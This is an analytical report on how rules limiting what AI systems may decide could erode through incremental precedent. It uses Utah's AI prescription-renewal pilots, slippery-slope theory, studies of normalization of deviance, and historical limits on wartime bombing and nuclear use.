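# How limits on delegating authority to AI could erode through incremental precedent

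## Limits on what AI may decide, and what counts as their erosion

Governments, companies and professions restrict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may decide or do without a person. Some of these restrictions are laws, such as the American rule that only licensed clinicians may prescribe medicine. Others are military directives, company policies or unwritten professional habits. Many people who study AI governance fear that such restrictions will erode gradually, as an authority accepts one exception, then a slightly larger one, until after some years the original rule covers very little. Whether that happens is a question of fact, but the answer depends on what counts as erosion.

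### One decision, five degrees of human involvement

In the United States, a patient who runs out of refills for blood pressure tablets needs a licensed professional to renew the prescription. Mello grants in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that this burdens everyone, since handling emailed requests is unpaid work and many long-term prescriptions hardly change from year to year. In January 2026, Utah began to let a chatbot from the company Doctronic take over part of the task under a "regulatory sandbox", a state programme that lets officials temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI.

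The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It runs for twelve months, with one possible extension. A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The chatbot may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass difficult cases to a physician.

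Delegating authority to a system means letting it decide or act on someone's behalf without a person deciding each case. Engineers have long graded delegation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea machines. A five-level scale is enough for most cases.

| Level | Renewing a prescription | Attacking a target |
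|---|---|---|
| Human decision | A physician judges the request and writes the renewal | An officer picks the target and orders the strike |
| Machine proposal (a decision-support system) | Software suggests an answer; the physician decides and acts | Software ranks possible targets; the officer chooses and orders |
| Human in the loop | The system prepares the renewal and sends it only after a physician approves | The weapon tracks the target and fires only after an operator approves |
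| Human on the loop | The system sends renewals by itself; a person watches and can stop them | The weapon fires by itself; an operator watches and can stop it |
| No human | People learn of the renewal afterwards, or never | People learn of the attack afterwards, or never |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, treats the step from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as the critical one. At that step, a person stops approving each action and instead sets limits in advance, can halt the system in real time, and audits a sample later.

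Utah's later phases don't fit the labels well. A physician who reads the file after the renewal has gone out cannot stop it, but a pharmacist can, because the system must mark its renewals as AI-made and the pharmacist may refer any of them to a physician. Someone is therefore still on the loop, but no longer the person for whom the licensing rule reserved the judgment. State officials speak of "continued clinical oversight" in the final phase, but that phrase doesn't specify who can stop a renewal or when.

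### Who signs and who decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off on decisions. A limit on delegation can therefore remain formally in place after people have lost the real authority it was meant to protect.

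The Utah agreement contains an unusually clear example. It protects clinicians from discipline if they rely on the chatbot and take part "solely by being the named prescriber", without any contact with the patient. The prescription still carries a licensed human's name, but no licensed human has examined the case.

Even in the first phase, where a physician approves every renewal, it is hard to say who decides. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Doctors were in the loop, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle said, "but the AI is still doing all the work." The high agreement could mean that the system is good, or that tired reviewers, who were Doctronic's own physicians,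 mostly went along with it. The reviewers asked for more information in the remaining cases and thought 31 percent of the system's refusals too cautious, which is some evidence that they were not just going along. Properly separating the two explanations would require hiding the recommendations from reviewers, or planting wrong ones and counting how many they catch.

Human approval of an AI system's decisions can become a formality. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must click through repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts approval as substantive only if the person can inspect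 the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. Meaningful human control, a phrase that recurs in debates about weapons, likewise requires that the person have the time, information and power to change the outcome.

Real authority can also lie in how a system was designed, before anyone uses it to make a decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system often defines the question before anyone answers it, as when a person's need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score. The organisation that signs off on the decision may also be unable to change the system's leanings, because a vendor built them in. Park calculates how much it takes to overcome such leanings. Suppose that a model, given a neutral prompt, recommends one of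 two options with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half. To reverse the recommendation, new context must shift the model's behaviour by at least ½ ln[1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))], in units of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The minimum is about 0.51 for *p* = 0.90, 1.61 for 0.99 and 2.76 for 0.999. In tests on business decisions, Park compared versions of one open model from before and after the training with which vendors instil their chosen values. The trained version changed its recommendation much less readily when the circumstances gave good reason to. These results don't prove that managers obey the model, but they do mean that a manager who asks again with better context may get the same answer for reasons that nobody in the organisation can see or change.

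### Four ways a limit changes

In this report, a limit is any rule or shared expectation that reserves some decision for people or forbids some act. A norm is a limit, written or unwritten, that rests on a shared sense of what is acceptable. A precedent is an earlier act whose acceptance makes a similar later act easier to justify, whether or not a court is involved. The baseline is the fixed starting point for measuring later changes.

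A firebreak is a recognised line between restraint and escalation that everyone can see being crossed. "No renewal leaves without a physician's approval" would serve as one, since a single unapproved renewal crosses it. "Physicians review 5 to 10 percent a month" would not, because a company could go from 10 percent to 5 without breaking the rule. A later cut to 3 percent would then look trivial compared with 5, though not compared with the baseline, when physicians reviewed every renewal in advance.

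Limits change in four ways, and they leave very different traces.

In open revision, those in charge announce that they are changing the limit and give their reasons and evidence. Utah's second renewal pilot, with the company Legion Health, is close to a model example. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the system in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, and then in more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, before review drops to a monthly sample. Because these pass marks are written down, anyone who thinks they are too low can argue against them. The Doctronic agreement lists what to measure but sets no pass mark, so a decision to loosen review would be harder for an outsider to contest.

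In an open breach, someone knowingly and visibly breaks the limit, as when a clinic lets software prescribe without a waiver. The effect on the limit depends on the response. If the authorities punish the clinic, the limit may end up stronger than before.

Reinterpretation keeps a limit's wording but changes what it covers. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the Doctronic pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. In the announcement, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the sandbox law, presented the pilot as reinforcing the principle of "doctor, not device". That is defensible for the first phase, when a physician approves each renewal. If the same slogan were used in the last phase, it would describe renewals that no doctor had seen.

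Practice can change unnoticed, without anyone rewording the rule or deciding to change it. A reviewer with a long queue may, for example, start to skim. Mitchell and colleagues add a slower mechanism. The more a system does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they would need to step in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. After some years there may be no competent reviewer left, even though the rule still requires one.

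Erosion here means the weakening of a limit through steps that nobody judged against the limit's original purpose. The clearest case is a change that nobody notices. Reinterpreting a limit also counts, unless someone asked whether the new reading still serves the purpose of the old one. An open breach is not erosion when it happens, but it becomes part of erosion if others let it stand and then cite it as precedent. Openly revising a limit does not count, even if the new limit is much weaker or the revision is a mistake. However, a series of revisions, each made for its own reasons, can still amount to erosion if everyone compares each change only with the one before and nobody goes back to the baseline.

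The definition is narrow so that the theory can be refuted. If every loosening counted as erosion, every loosening would confirm that limits erode, and the definition would cover both a legislature that changed its mind on good evidence and a profession that had stopped paying attention. Calling a change erosion does not imply that the result is bad, since the limit may have been foolish.

The distinction matters in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. When the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, it gave the reason for the old rule, which is that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports the board's head as saying that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. State officials refused to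 suspend it. They said in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory.

Two weeks later, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered three options for giving the system access to patients' health records and recommended encouraging access without requiring it. This looks like revision, though contentious, because the state gave its reasons publicly and addressed the board's main concern, which was what a prescriber needs to know before renewing a prescription.

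Yet the memorandum also compared the pilot with how American clinicians routinely renew prescriptions, which is a different baseline from the rule's purpose. Doctronic, which had an interest in this being true, contends in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical interaction. If so, the limit reserving renewals for human judgment had weakened before AI was involved, and "no worse than current practice" is a lower standard than the board intended.

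In October 2026, Utah approved another company's AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). This did not violate the ban on new prescriptions in the Doctronic agreement, which bound only Doctronic, but it showed within the year that the ban was not the limit of what the state would allow. The order of events does not show whether the renewals made this decision easier or whether the state made it independently. The Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, so it had produced little evidence about what happens when no physician checks beforehand. If officials relied on it anyway, they treated it more as a precedent than as a test.

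### The question, and why wars bear on it

The dispute comes down to three questions, which people often conflate. The first is whether limits give way in steps, with a later step depending on an earlier one having been accepted. The second is whether steps in one field cause steps in another, so that AI prescribing makes it easier to automate welfare decisions or military targeting. The third is whether anyone could detect this while the old arrangement is still easy enough to restore.

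A series of ever larger permissions does not show that precedent caused them, because better and cheaper systems would produce the same series. Comparing fields is even less conclusive, since they are all buying from the same few suppliers at once. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello warned of scope creep, in which approving a particular use soon leads to "a much larger presence of AI in healthcare than we originally envisioned". This is an experienced observer's impression, and it is compatible with either precedent or better technology as the cause. Some writers attribute erosion mainly to the accepted steps themselves, others to interest, capability or how clear the limit is.

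The evidence from AI is too recent to settle the choice between them on its own. Wartime limits on bombing cities, submarine attacks, poison gas and nuclear weapons offer older evidence. Many of these limits were explicit, which gives a baseline for judging later changes. In 1939, for example, a submarine commander had a written rule about the safety of merchant crews. The limits also came under severe pressure, which a rule about prescriptions may never face. Because the archives are open, historians can often read what leaders thought they were doing when they allowed an exception, whereas a company's reasons for relaxing a review usually stay private.

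The comparison is weak in two places. First, belligerents can answer a breach in kind. Fear of retaliation may preserve a limit, but it may also make the limit collapse quickly once each side believes the other has already broken it. A hospital that automates its renewals faces no retaliation. Its customers may like the convenience, and its competitors may copy it. A limit that survived in war through mutual fear therefore tells us little about a market without that fear. Second, regulators can order the hospital to stop, but no regulator had authority over the belligerents of 1940, so a limit that failed in war might have survived under a working civil authority.

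The other weakness of the comparison is that the reasons for limiting AI can weaken as the technology improves. Poison gas also improved between the wars, but the reasons for forbidding it did not weaken. Many limits on AI rest on the fact, or the belief, that the systems make mistakes a competent person would not. If the systems stop making those mistakes, the purpose of the limit requires loosening it. Few weapons bans in history became less justified each year, so the wartime record can show how limits fail under pressure but is a poor guide to when they should change.

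## The case that each accepted step prepares the next

Volokh (2003) argued in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that a small exception can lead to a larger one even when people can easily tell the two apart. He counts an exception A as a slippery slope if it substantially raises the probability that other people will later bring about B. The people who decide on B are often not those who allowed A, and they may see the line between the two clearly and still choose to cross it. The usual defence of a small exception, that anyone can distinguish it from a larger one, therefore doesn't rule out a slippery slope. For example, renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets is plainly different from starting a patient on opioids, but letting an AI do the first could still make others more likely to let it do the second.

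Volokh, a legal scholar, also described when one step does not lead to the next. Suppose 30 percent of voters want no street cameras, 40 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 30 percent want both. The middle group can vote with those who want both to install cameras, then with those who want neither to keep face recognition out. As long as nobody's preferences shift, an unpopular second step stays unpopular after the first is taken. Anyone who thinks that limits erode by precedent therefore has to explain what changes this outcome. Volokh wrote about legislatures and courts, and suggested only that much of his analysis may also apply to administrative decisions, which set many of the limits on AI.

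### How one exception makes the next easier

People tend to compare a proposal with the way things are now. Most lack the time to study small changes, so they ignore them or defer to whichever respected institution is in favour. Journalists lose interest too, since the sixth step in a series makes a poor story. Accepting a step also changes which options look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which people asked to pick the better deal between a cheap camera and a mid-range one split evenly. When the researchers added an expensive model, people preferred the mid-range camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. A health department choosing between full review of AI decisions, a 10 percent sample and no review may settle on the sample as a compromise. A few years later, if full review has dropped off the agenda, the same preference for the middle option would lead it to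 choose 3 percent, between 10 percent and none.

An exception can also make the next one cheaper. In another of Volokh's examples, 20 percent of voters oppose all street cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want both. Three in ten of those who want cameras would still vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore fails with 42 percent of the vote, but one for plain cameras passes with 56 percent. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60 percent even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. Those who wanted only plain cameras, and voted for them, helped bring about the result they liked least.

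AI systems have shared costs of this kind. A company that connects its chatbot to patients' health records for renewals, as Utah encourages, has already paid for part of what it would need to start new prescriptions. It also has customers, and staff who have learned from their early mistakes. Volokh gives the example of a state that legalises marijuana but bans advertising for it, which creates an industry with the money and the motive to attack the ban. Once the pilot has made patients used to quick renewals, they would also have something to lose if the state went back to the old rule.

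People also treat the fact that something is allowed as evidence that it is safe or right. This is often sensible. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote can reasonably infer from the ban on it that experts consider it dangerous. It becomes a problem when everyone relies on the earlier decision and nobody re-examines it. In 1979, the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of email and web browsing in 2001, both sides argued over how closely it resembled the telephone case, and few asked whether the Court had decided that case correctly. Volokh expected this kind of deference mainly on complex subjects where people trust the authorities and have no strong views of their own. It should be weaker where the public suspects that a decision was a favour to special interests.

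Experience with an exception can also mislead. If crime happens to fall after a new law passes, people credit the law, and the officials who judge it are often the ones who proposed it, much as Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its chatbot. Better evaluation would help, and Volokh advises opponents of B to demand it while A is still under debate, when they have more bargaining power.

The best-known account of people treating past success as proof of safety is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. Engineers found such damage after a flight in 1981. After studying it, they concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and the shuttle kept flying. From then on, they could compare new damage with damage that earlier flights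 had survived. In January 1986, a seal failed on a cold morning and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers had followed their review procedures and written down their reasons, rather than conspiring to break the rules. Giving reasons at each step therefore does not prevent erosion if the reasons refer only to the step before. We can't learn from this case how often this happens, because organisations also tolerate many small departures from their plans that never hurt anyone, and books are rarely written about those.

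Vague wording lets this process go further. When a rule's limits are unclear, most observers will accept any answer within a certain range, so one judge can go slightly beyond the last case and the next can start from there. Judges are also used to presenting their decisions as faithful to precedent, and may come to believe that the rule was always this broad. The reasons for a decision lose their qualifications in the same way. In the telephone case, the Court reasoned partly that customers knew the phone company kept records, because they saw their long-distance calls on the bill. That reason did not apply to the internet, and by 2001 it had dropped out of the debate. This matters because, as *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* explains, decisions in law and public policy usually need a justification, so a slippery slope of actions also involves a series of arguments.

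Finally, human reviewers can get worse at reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues' warning that operators lose the skill to step in has some support from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else that changed in those months may explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, though, a hospital that later runs a fair test of doctors against the system will find the system does better, partly because the doctors' skills have declined since the hospital bought it.

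*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from single rules to whole societies. It argues that economies and states have served people partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some leverage even where the law protects them badly. As AI takes over the work, that leverage shrinks, although no single replacement looks like a surrender of control. Losses in one area then cause losses in another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the laws that would have restrained them. The paper reasons from present incentives and does not measure how far this process has gone. Most of its argument does not depend on precedent, since firms would automate to keep up with their competitors even if nobody cited an earlier step. It is relevant here because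 it explains why people might be unable to go back by the time they want to.

### When practice sets the standard

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argues that norms can arise from the way weapons are developed and used, as well as from public argument. Many scholars of international relations have traced norms to public argument, in which campaigners persuade governments, governments negotiate a rule, and soldiers are then expected to follow it. The paper distinguishes fundamental norms, such as human rights, which concern what is morally or legally right, from procedural norms, such as speed, efficiency or obedience to the chain of command, which concern what works inside an organisation. Procedural norms take shape while engineers and soldiers develop, test and use a weapon, mostly out of public view. Once a procedure is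 routine, it can define in practice what the fundamental norm requires.

Diplomats have struggled for years to define meaningful human control over weapons, while operators work every day with systems that determine how much information they get and how many seconds they have to decide. In *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, Huelss (2019) argued that routines like these have more influence than abstract legal norms because people use them to judge whether they have acted properly. Common practice comes to seem like proper practice. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (E-International Relations), Bode and Huelss contend that the everyday use of partly automated air defences had already created an unspoken standard of acceptable control, which makes it harder to negotiate a stricter one. Utah's officials reasoned similarly when they compared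 their chatbot with how clinicians commonly renew prescriptions.

The theory fills a gap in Volokh's account, which deals mainly with people who vote or rule on something, by explaining how a limit can weaken when nobody has proposed to change it. But the theory does not predict the direction of change, because routine can protect a limit as well as weaken it. Bode and Huelss note that the US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after investing heavily in them, and that its culture made it reluctant to leave attack decisions to software.

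The theory is also hard to test, because if every established practice counts as a norm, no practice could fail to become one. Better evidence would be officials rejecting a stricter rule because existing systems would not meet it, or operators coming to defend a procedure they had once objected to. Either would show that the practice had changed what people were willing to accept, which the spread of a technology alone does not show.

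### What the experiments found

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports laboratory studies designed to test whether people tolerate wrongdoing more readily when it grows slowly. In the first study, 76 people, most of them students, looked at 16 pictures of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies. Each picture came with an estimate of the jar's value, which they could approve or reject. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but the computer checked one time in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far off.

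Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a sudden jump to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose to $14 by about 40 cents a round. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of them, and the other group approved 24 percent. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an expected fine of 50 cents, so it was close to an even bet, and a slight influence could change the decision.

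In a second study, 74 people approved or rejected estimates for twelve rounds and then gave their own, with payment for accuracy. In the last two approval rounds, they approved 43 percent of the estimates after a slow climb and 12 percent after a jump. Their own estimates averaged $11.14 after the slow climb and $10.23 after the jump. The slow climb seems to have shifted people's beliefs about the jar as well as their willingness to approve, although they clearly did not believe the $14 figure. An institution would need to give an independent measurement to reviewers who have lost track of the truth, and to change the incentives of those who know the truth and approve anyway.

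Neither study now provides much evidence. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint papers. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. The 2009 percentages are no longer good evidence that the effect exists, although one failed replication does not prove that it is zero.

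*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments that found something similar in people's own cheating. According to the Association for Psychological Science, in *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people whose opportunities to cheat began small and gradually grew cheated at twice the rate of people in the other conditions. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards do not apply. Small offences are easier to excuse, and people can then use the same excuse for the next offence. Reeck (2025) notes in *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* that the work also suggests a remedy, since people disengaged less when they were concentrating on preventing harm or loss.

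By contrast, Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* describes four experiments in which people were more willing to commit serious corruption when the chance came all at once than when they approached it gradually. A person who commits one large offence has to excuse it only once. The Association for Psychological Science also calls the evidence mixed in *Crimes and misdemeanors*, since some people go on to worse lapses after a minor one and others try to make amends.

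Even if the effect replicated well, it would only loosely predict how a regulator or a hospital behaves. In these experiments, people decide alone, for small sums, within one session. An institution has written rules, lawyers, rivals and sometimes a colleague who remembers why a rule exists. It also has staff turnover, which an hour-long experiment can't reproduce, so after ten years the person approving the next step may never have seen the baseline. The experiments also concern plain dishonesty, whereas an official who extends an AI pilot usually believes it will help people and may be right. At most, the laboratory evidence makes one mechanism plausible, without showing that institutions drift.

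### Sixteen small steps

How far delegation spreads can depend heavily on the rules for making and refusing proposals. Suppose an agency issues 10 percent of its decisions without human review and will accept any proposal to raise that share by up to 5 percentage points above its current level. Sixteen 5-point increases would bring the share to 90 percent. If the agency instead forbade any total rise of more than 15 points above the original 10 percent, the share would stop at 25 percent after three such increases, and the agency would refuse a fourth, however small.

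Proposals can also fail. If each passes with probability 0.9 and a single refusal ends the process, the chance that all sixteen pass is 0.9 to the sixteenth power, or about 18.5 percent. In practice, a refusal is rarely final. If the proposer can keep trying, the agency reaches 90 percent after an average of 16 ÷ 0.9 proposals, or about 18. Under a stricter rule, each refusal would also undo the last accepted step, unless the agency is already at its baseline.

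| Chance that a proposal passes | Chance of all 16 steps if one refusal ends the matter | Average proposals needed if refused steps can return | Average proposals needed if each refusal also undoes a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.5% | 18 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.0015% | 32 | 272 |
| 0.3 | about 4 in a billion | 53 | about 3.4 million |

Even an agency that refuses seven proposals in ten reaches 90 percent after about 53 proposals if its refusals only keep things as they are. If each refusal also reversed a step, the agency would in effect never reach 90 percent. For an agency that accepts nine in ten, reversing steps hardly matters, and only the fixed cap would help.

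This argument is purely logical and is not evidence of how any real agency behaves. It shows that a limit can erode even when the chance of acceptance is the same at every step, so that nobody becomes more tolerant, no supplier gains influence and no reviewer loses skill. Repeated proposals are enough, provided that people measure each change from current practice and never reverse one. A limit that has loosened sixteen times is therefore weak evidence for most of the mechanisms that Volokh describes. If those mechanisms were at work, later proposals should pass more easily than earlier ones of the same size.

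### Would this forbid every exception?

The standard objection to slippery-slope arguments is that they would rule out every exception, even a pilot program that saves lives, because any exception might lead to a worse one. Volokh accepts part of this. He notes that societies have to permit some searches and some restrictions on speech, and that the risk each carries is often worth taking. Where the danger is serious, he suggests a presumption against even small changes unless the benefit is large enough.

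Refusing A makes sense if A's benefit is smaller than the harm of B multiplied by the increase in B's probability that A causes. If B would do twenty times as much harm as A does good, refusal is the better choice only if A raises the probability of B by more than 5 percentage points. People rarely know these numbers, but anyone arguing seriously for refusal still has to name a mechanism by which A makes B more likely, such as a new lobby or a cost that disappears, and show that it applies in this case. They also have to show that A makes a difference, because if competition would bring about B anyway, refusing A gives up its benefit without preventing B. The same question, whether the first step made a difference, arises about the first exceptions in British bombing policy.

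The argument also requires B to be a bad outcome when it arrives. This is harder to show for AI than for most of Volokh's examples, because the reasons for a limit can weaken as systems improve. The people who accept B in five years may know more than the people who fear it now. The argument is strongest where the reason for the limit will not fade, such as keeping someone accountable or preserving the ability to switch back.

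Finally, refusing A has to be better than allowing A while firmly blocking B. Volokh points out that fear of slippery slopes can lead voters to reject a useful measure that most of them want. His remedy is to block B in advance. A secure right to own guns, for instance, could make some gun owners more willing to accept registration. For AI, the equivalent would be a cap measured from the baseline, or an expiry date like the one in Utah's agreement with Doctronic. When a waiver lapses by default, anyone who wants to keep the exception has to win the argument again, and the old rule returns if officials refuse. This protects the limit only if officials are prepared to let the waiver lapse, which becomes harder as more patients come to rely on the service.

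## Three rival views of what makes limits give way or last

Officials deciding whether to renew a waiver consider both what they have accepted before and what they would lose now by refusing. If that loss decides the matter, earlier exceptions explain little. Some scholars put more weight on the limit itself, and expect a clear one embedded in other institutions to last. Others doubt that loosening needs a special explanation, because people often set limits before they know much and should change them as they learn.

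### When a limit becomes too costly to keep

Governments that accept rules against attacking civilians have often attacked them anyway. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, traces this to two motives, desperation and conquest. In a long war of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, leaders become desperate to win and to lose fewer of their own people. Starving or bombing enemy civilians lets them keep fighting with fewer losses and may persuade the enemy to give up. In a war of conquest, an invader who means to keep a territory may kill or expel people who could rebel later. In both cases, leaders break the rule when they think they would lose too much by keeping it. They don't first need to get used to smaller attacks, and any earlier exceptions are not the cause.

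Downes tested both motives on interstate wars between 1816 and 2003 and found that both mattered. The test used multivariate analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009) describes a version of the data that covers 100 wars. For each country in each war, the data include low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths. A separate yes-or-no entry records whether there is evidence that the government targeted civilians directly, since many civilians can die in a war even if nobody targets them.

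Neither democracy nor law seems to have done much to protect civilians in war. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) found that democracies killed about as many civilians as autocracies in wars of attrition, and perhaps more. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2011) compared states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions with states that had not, in wars from 1900 to 2003, and found no evidence that the signatories killed fewer civilians. But that comparison could miss an effect the conventions had on signatories and non-signatories alike, by changing what every government considered acceptable.

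American conduct in war is hard to reconcile with the view that precedent decides whether limits last. The United States set an enormous precedent for attacking civilians when it bombed Japan's cities in 1944 and 1945. Yet Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War*, argues that it did not target civilians in Iraq in 1991 or 2003, because it could quickly defeat a much weaker enemy without doing so. Another possible explanation is that Americans had come to judge such bombing more harshly since 1945, and two easy victories are not enough to tell whether this or the low pressure led to the restraint.

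A sharper test would compare two governments under equal pressure, only one of which had already accepted small exceptions. If precedent matters, the government that accepted exceptions is more likely to take the next step; if only pressure matters, both are equally likely to. Downes's statistics can't distinguish these explanations, because a long war produces both more desperation and more time for exceptions to accumulate. They also contain only a yes-or-no entry for each country, so the order in which its leaders relaxed their rules can be found only in the records of particular decisions.

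The historian Hew Strachan also criticizes Downes. In *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's book, Strachan (2008) calls him a reductionist who wants a single set of explanations for something complex. Strachan accuses Downes of blaming Germany's food shortage in the First World War entirely on the British blockade, although the Germans moved farm workers into the war effort and distributed food badly. This criticism concerns the blockade's effects and leaves Downes's account of why Britain imposed it mostly intact. Strachan does more damage to that account when he argues that the British expected hunger to turn ordinary Germans against the Kaiser. If so, pressure made leaders look for a new method, but a belief about German politics helped them choose the blockade.

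Pressure also doesn't explain whom a limit covered in the first place. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald argues that researchers have distorted their account of war by leaving out colonial wars, and compiles 193 of them from 1816 to 2003. Strachan recounts that when the British invaded Zululand in 1879, they destroyed its farming and sacked its capital, although Britain was in no danger. Downes could reply that conquest was always one of the two motives in his theory. Even so, someone studying limits on AI should ask whom a limit protected at the start as well as when it gave way.

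The parallel argument for AI replaces desperation with competition. Suppose a person who checks an AI system's decisions costs $60 an hour and needs three minutes for each. A company that checks every case pays $3 a case, while a rival that checks one in twenty pays an average of 15 cents. If a case brings in $2 before the cost of checking, the first company loses a dollar on each and the second earns $1.85. The first company must then raise its price, loosen its rule or leave the market, whether or not it has made exceptions before. Delay can do more harm than the cost of checking. If a rival's software reacts to an attack or a market movement in seconds, waiting for a person's approval may mean reacting too late. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same incentive in their account of gradual disempowerment.

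But for most companies, losing a market is far less serious than losing a war of attrition is for a country, and they may have customers who will pay for a human check. A regulator can also require every competitor to check every case, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. Someone who believes that competitive pressure decides whether limits last should therefore spend less effort on resisting small exceptions and more on lowering the cost of keeping the limit, or on making that cost the same for every competitor.

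### Lines that both sides can see

By the late 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons weaker than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners concluded that a small nuclear weapon was just another kind of artillery. The economist Thomas Schelling thought they had missed how enemies keep a war limited. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he argued that two enemies who both want some limit have to settle on the same one, usually without being able to discuss it. The limit depends on each expecting the other to recognise it, even if nothing physical distinguishes what falls on either side.

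Schelling proposed a test in which several people, sitting apart and with no prior arrangement, each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict the size, targets, number or anything else, and they win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicted that people who chose simple limits, such as no nuclear weapons at all, would find partners, while people who chose a particular size or distance would find few or none. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he made the same point about poison gas. Both sides can understand "no gas" without further explanation, but with "some gas" they have to guess how much, where and against whom.

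A limit that is a matter of degree also has no obvious stopping point. If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven are not. The first violation of an all-or-nothing line is dramatic, and whoever lets it pass knows they have conceded something. Both sides also have a reason to keep the line, since they know they may not find another to fall back on.

People who defend a line for these reasons must sometimes reject exceptions that look harmless or even useful. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalls a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected it unanimously and without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, likewise feared that commanders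 would be tempted to use it because it was so mild. Both groups wanted to keep nuclear explosions unthinkable, and they could object on that ground without believing that the first exception would do any damage.

Those who want to get rid of a line can use the same logic. Schelling warned that they may try to cross it where little is at stake, so that it no longer restrains them when they badly want to cross it. A company would sensibly start by automating prescriptions for blood pressure tablets whether it hoped to automate all prescribing or nothing more, so its first application reveals little about its plans.

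Schelling thought that precedent gives a limit its authority and can also take it away. Each war without nuclear weapons made their use in the next one less expected, while a violation would suddenly make it more expected. Around 1960, he thought that the main inhibition might vanish with the first use. He added that breaking one rule could weaken other, unbroken rules by showing that their authority was not guaranteed, and that some limits might turn out to have depended on the nuclear one. By 2005, he was less sure that the damage would be permanent. A second use might have made the weapons seem ordinary, or it might have horrified people into avoiding them even more.

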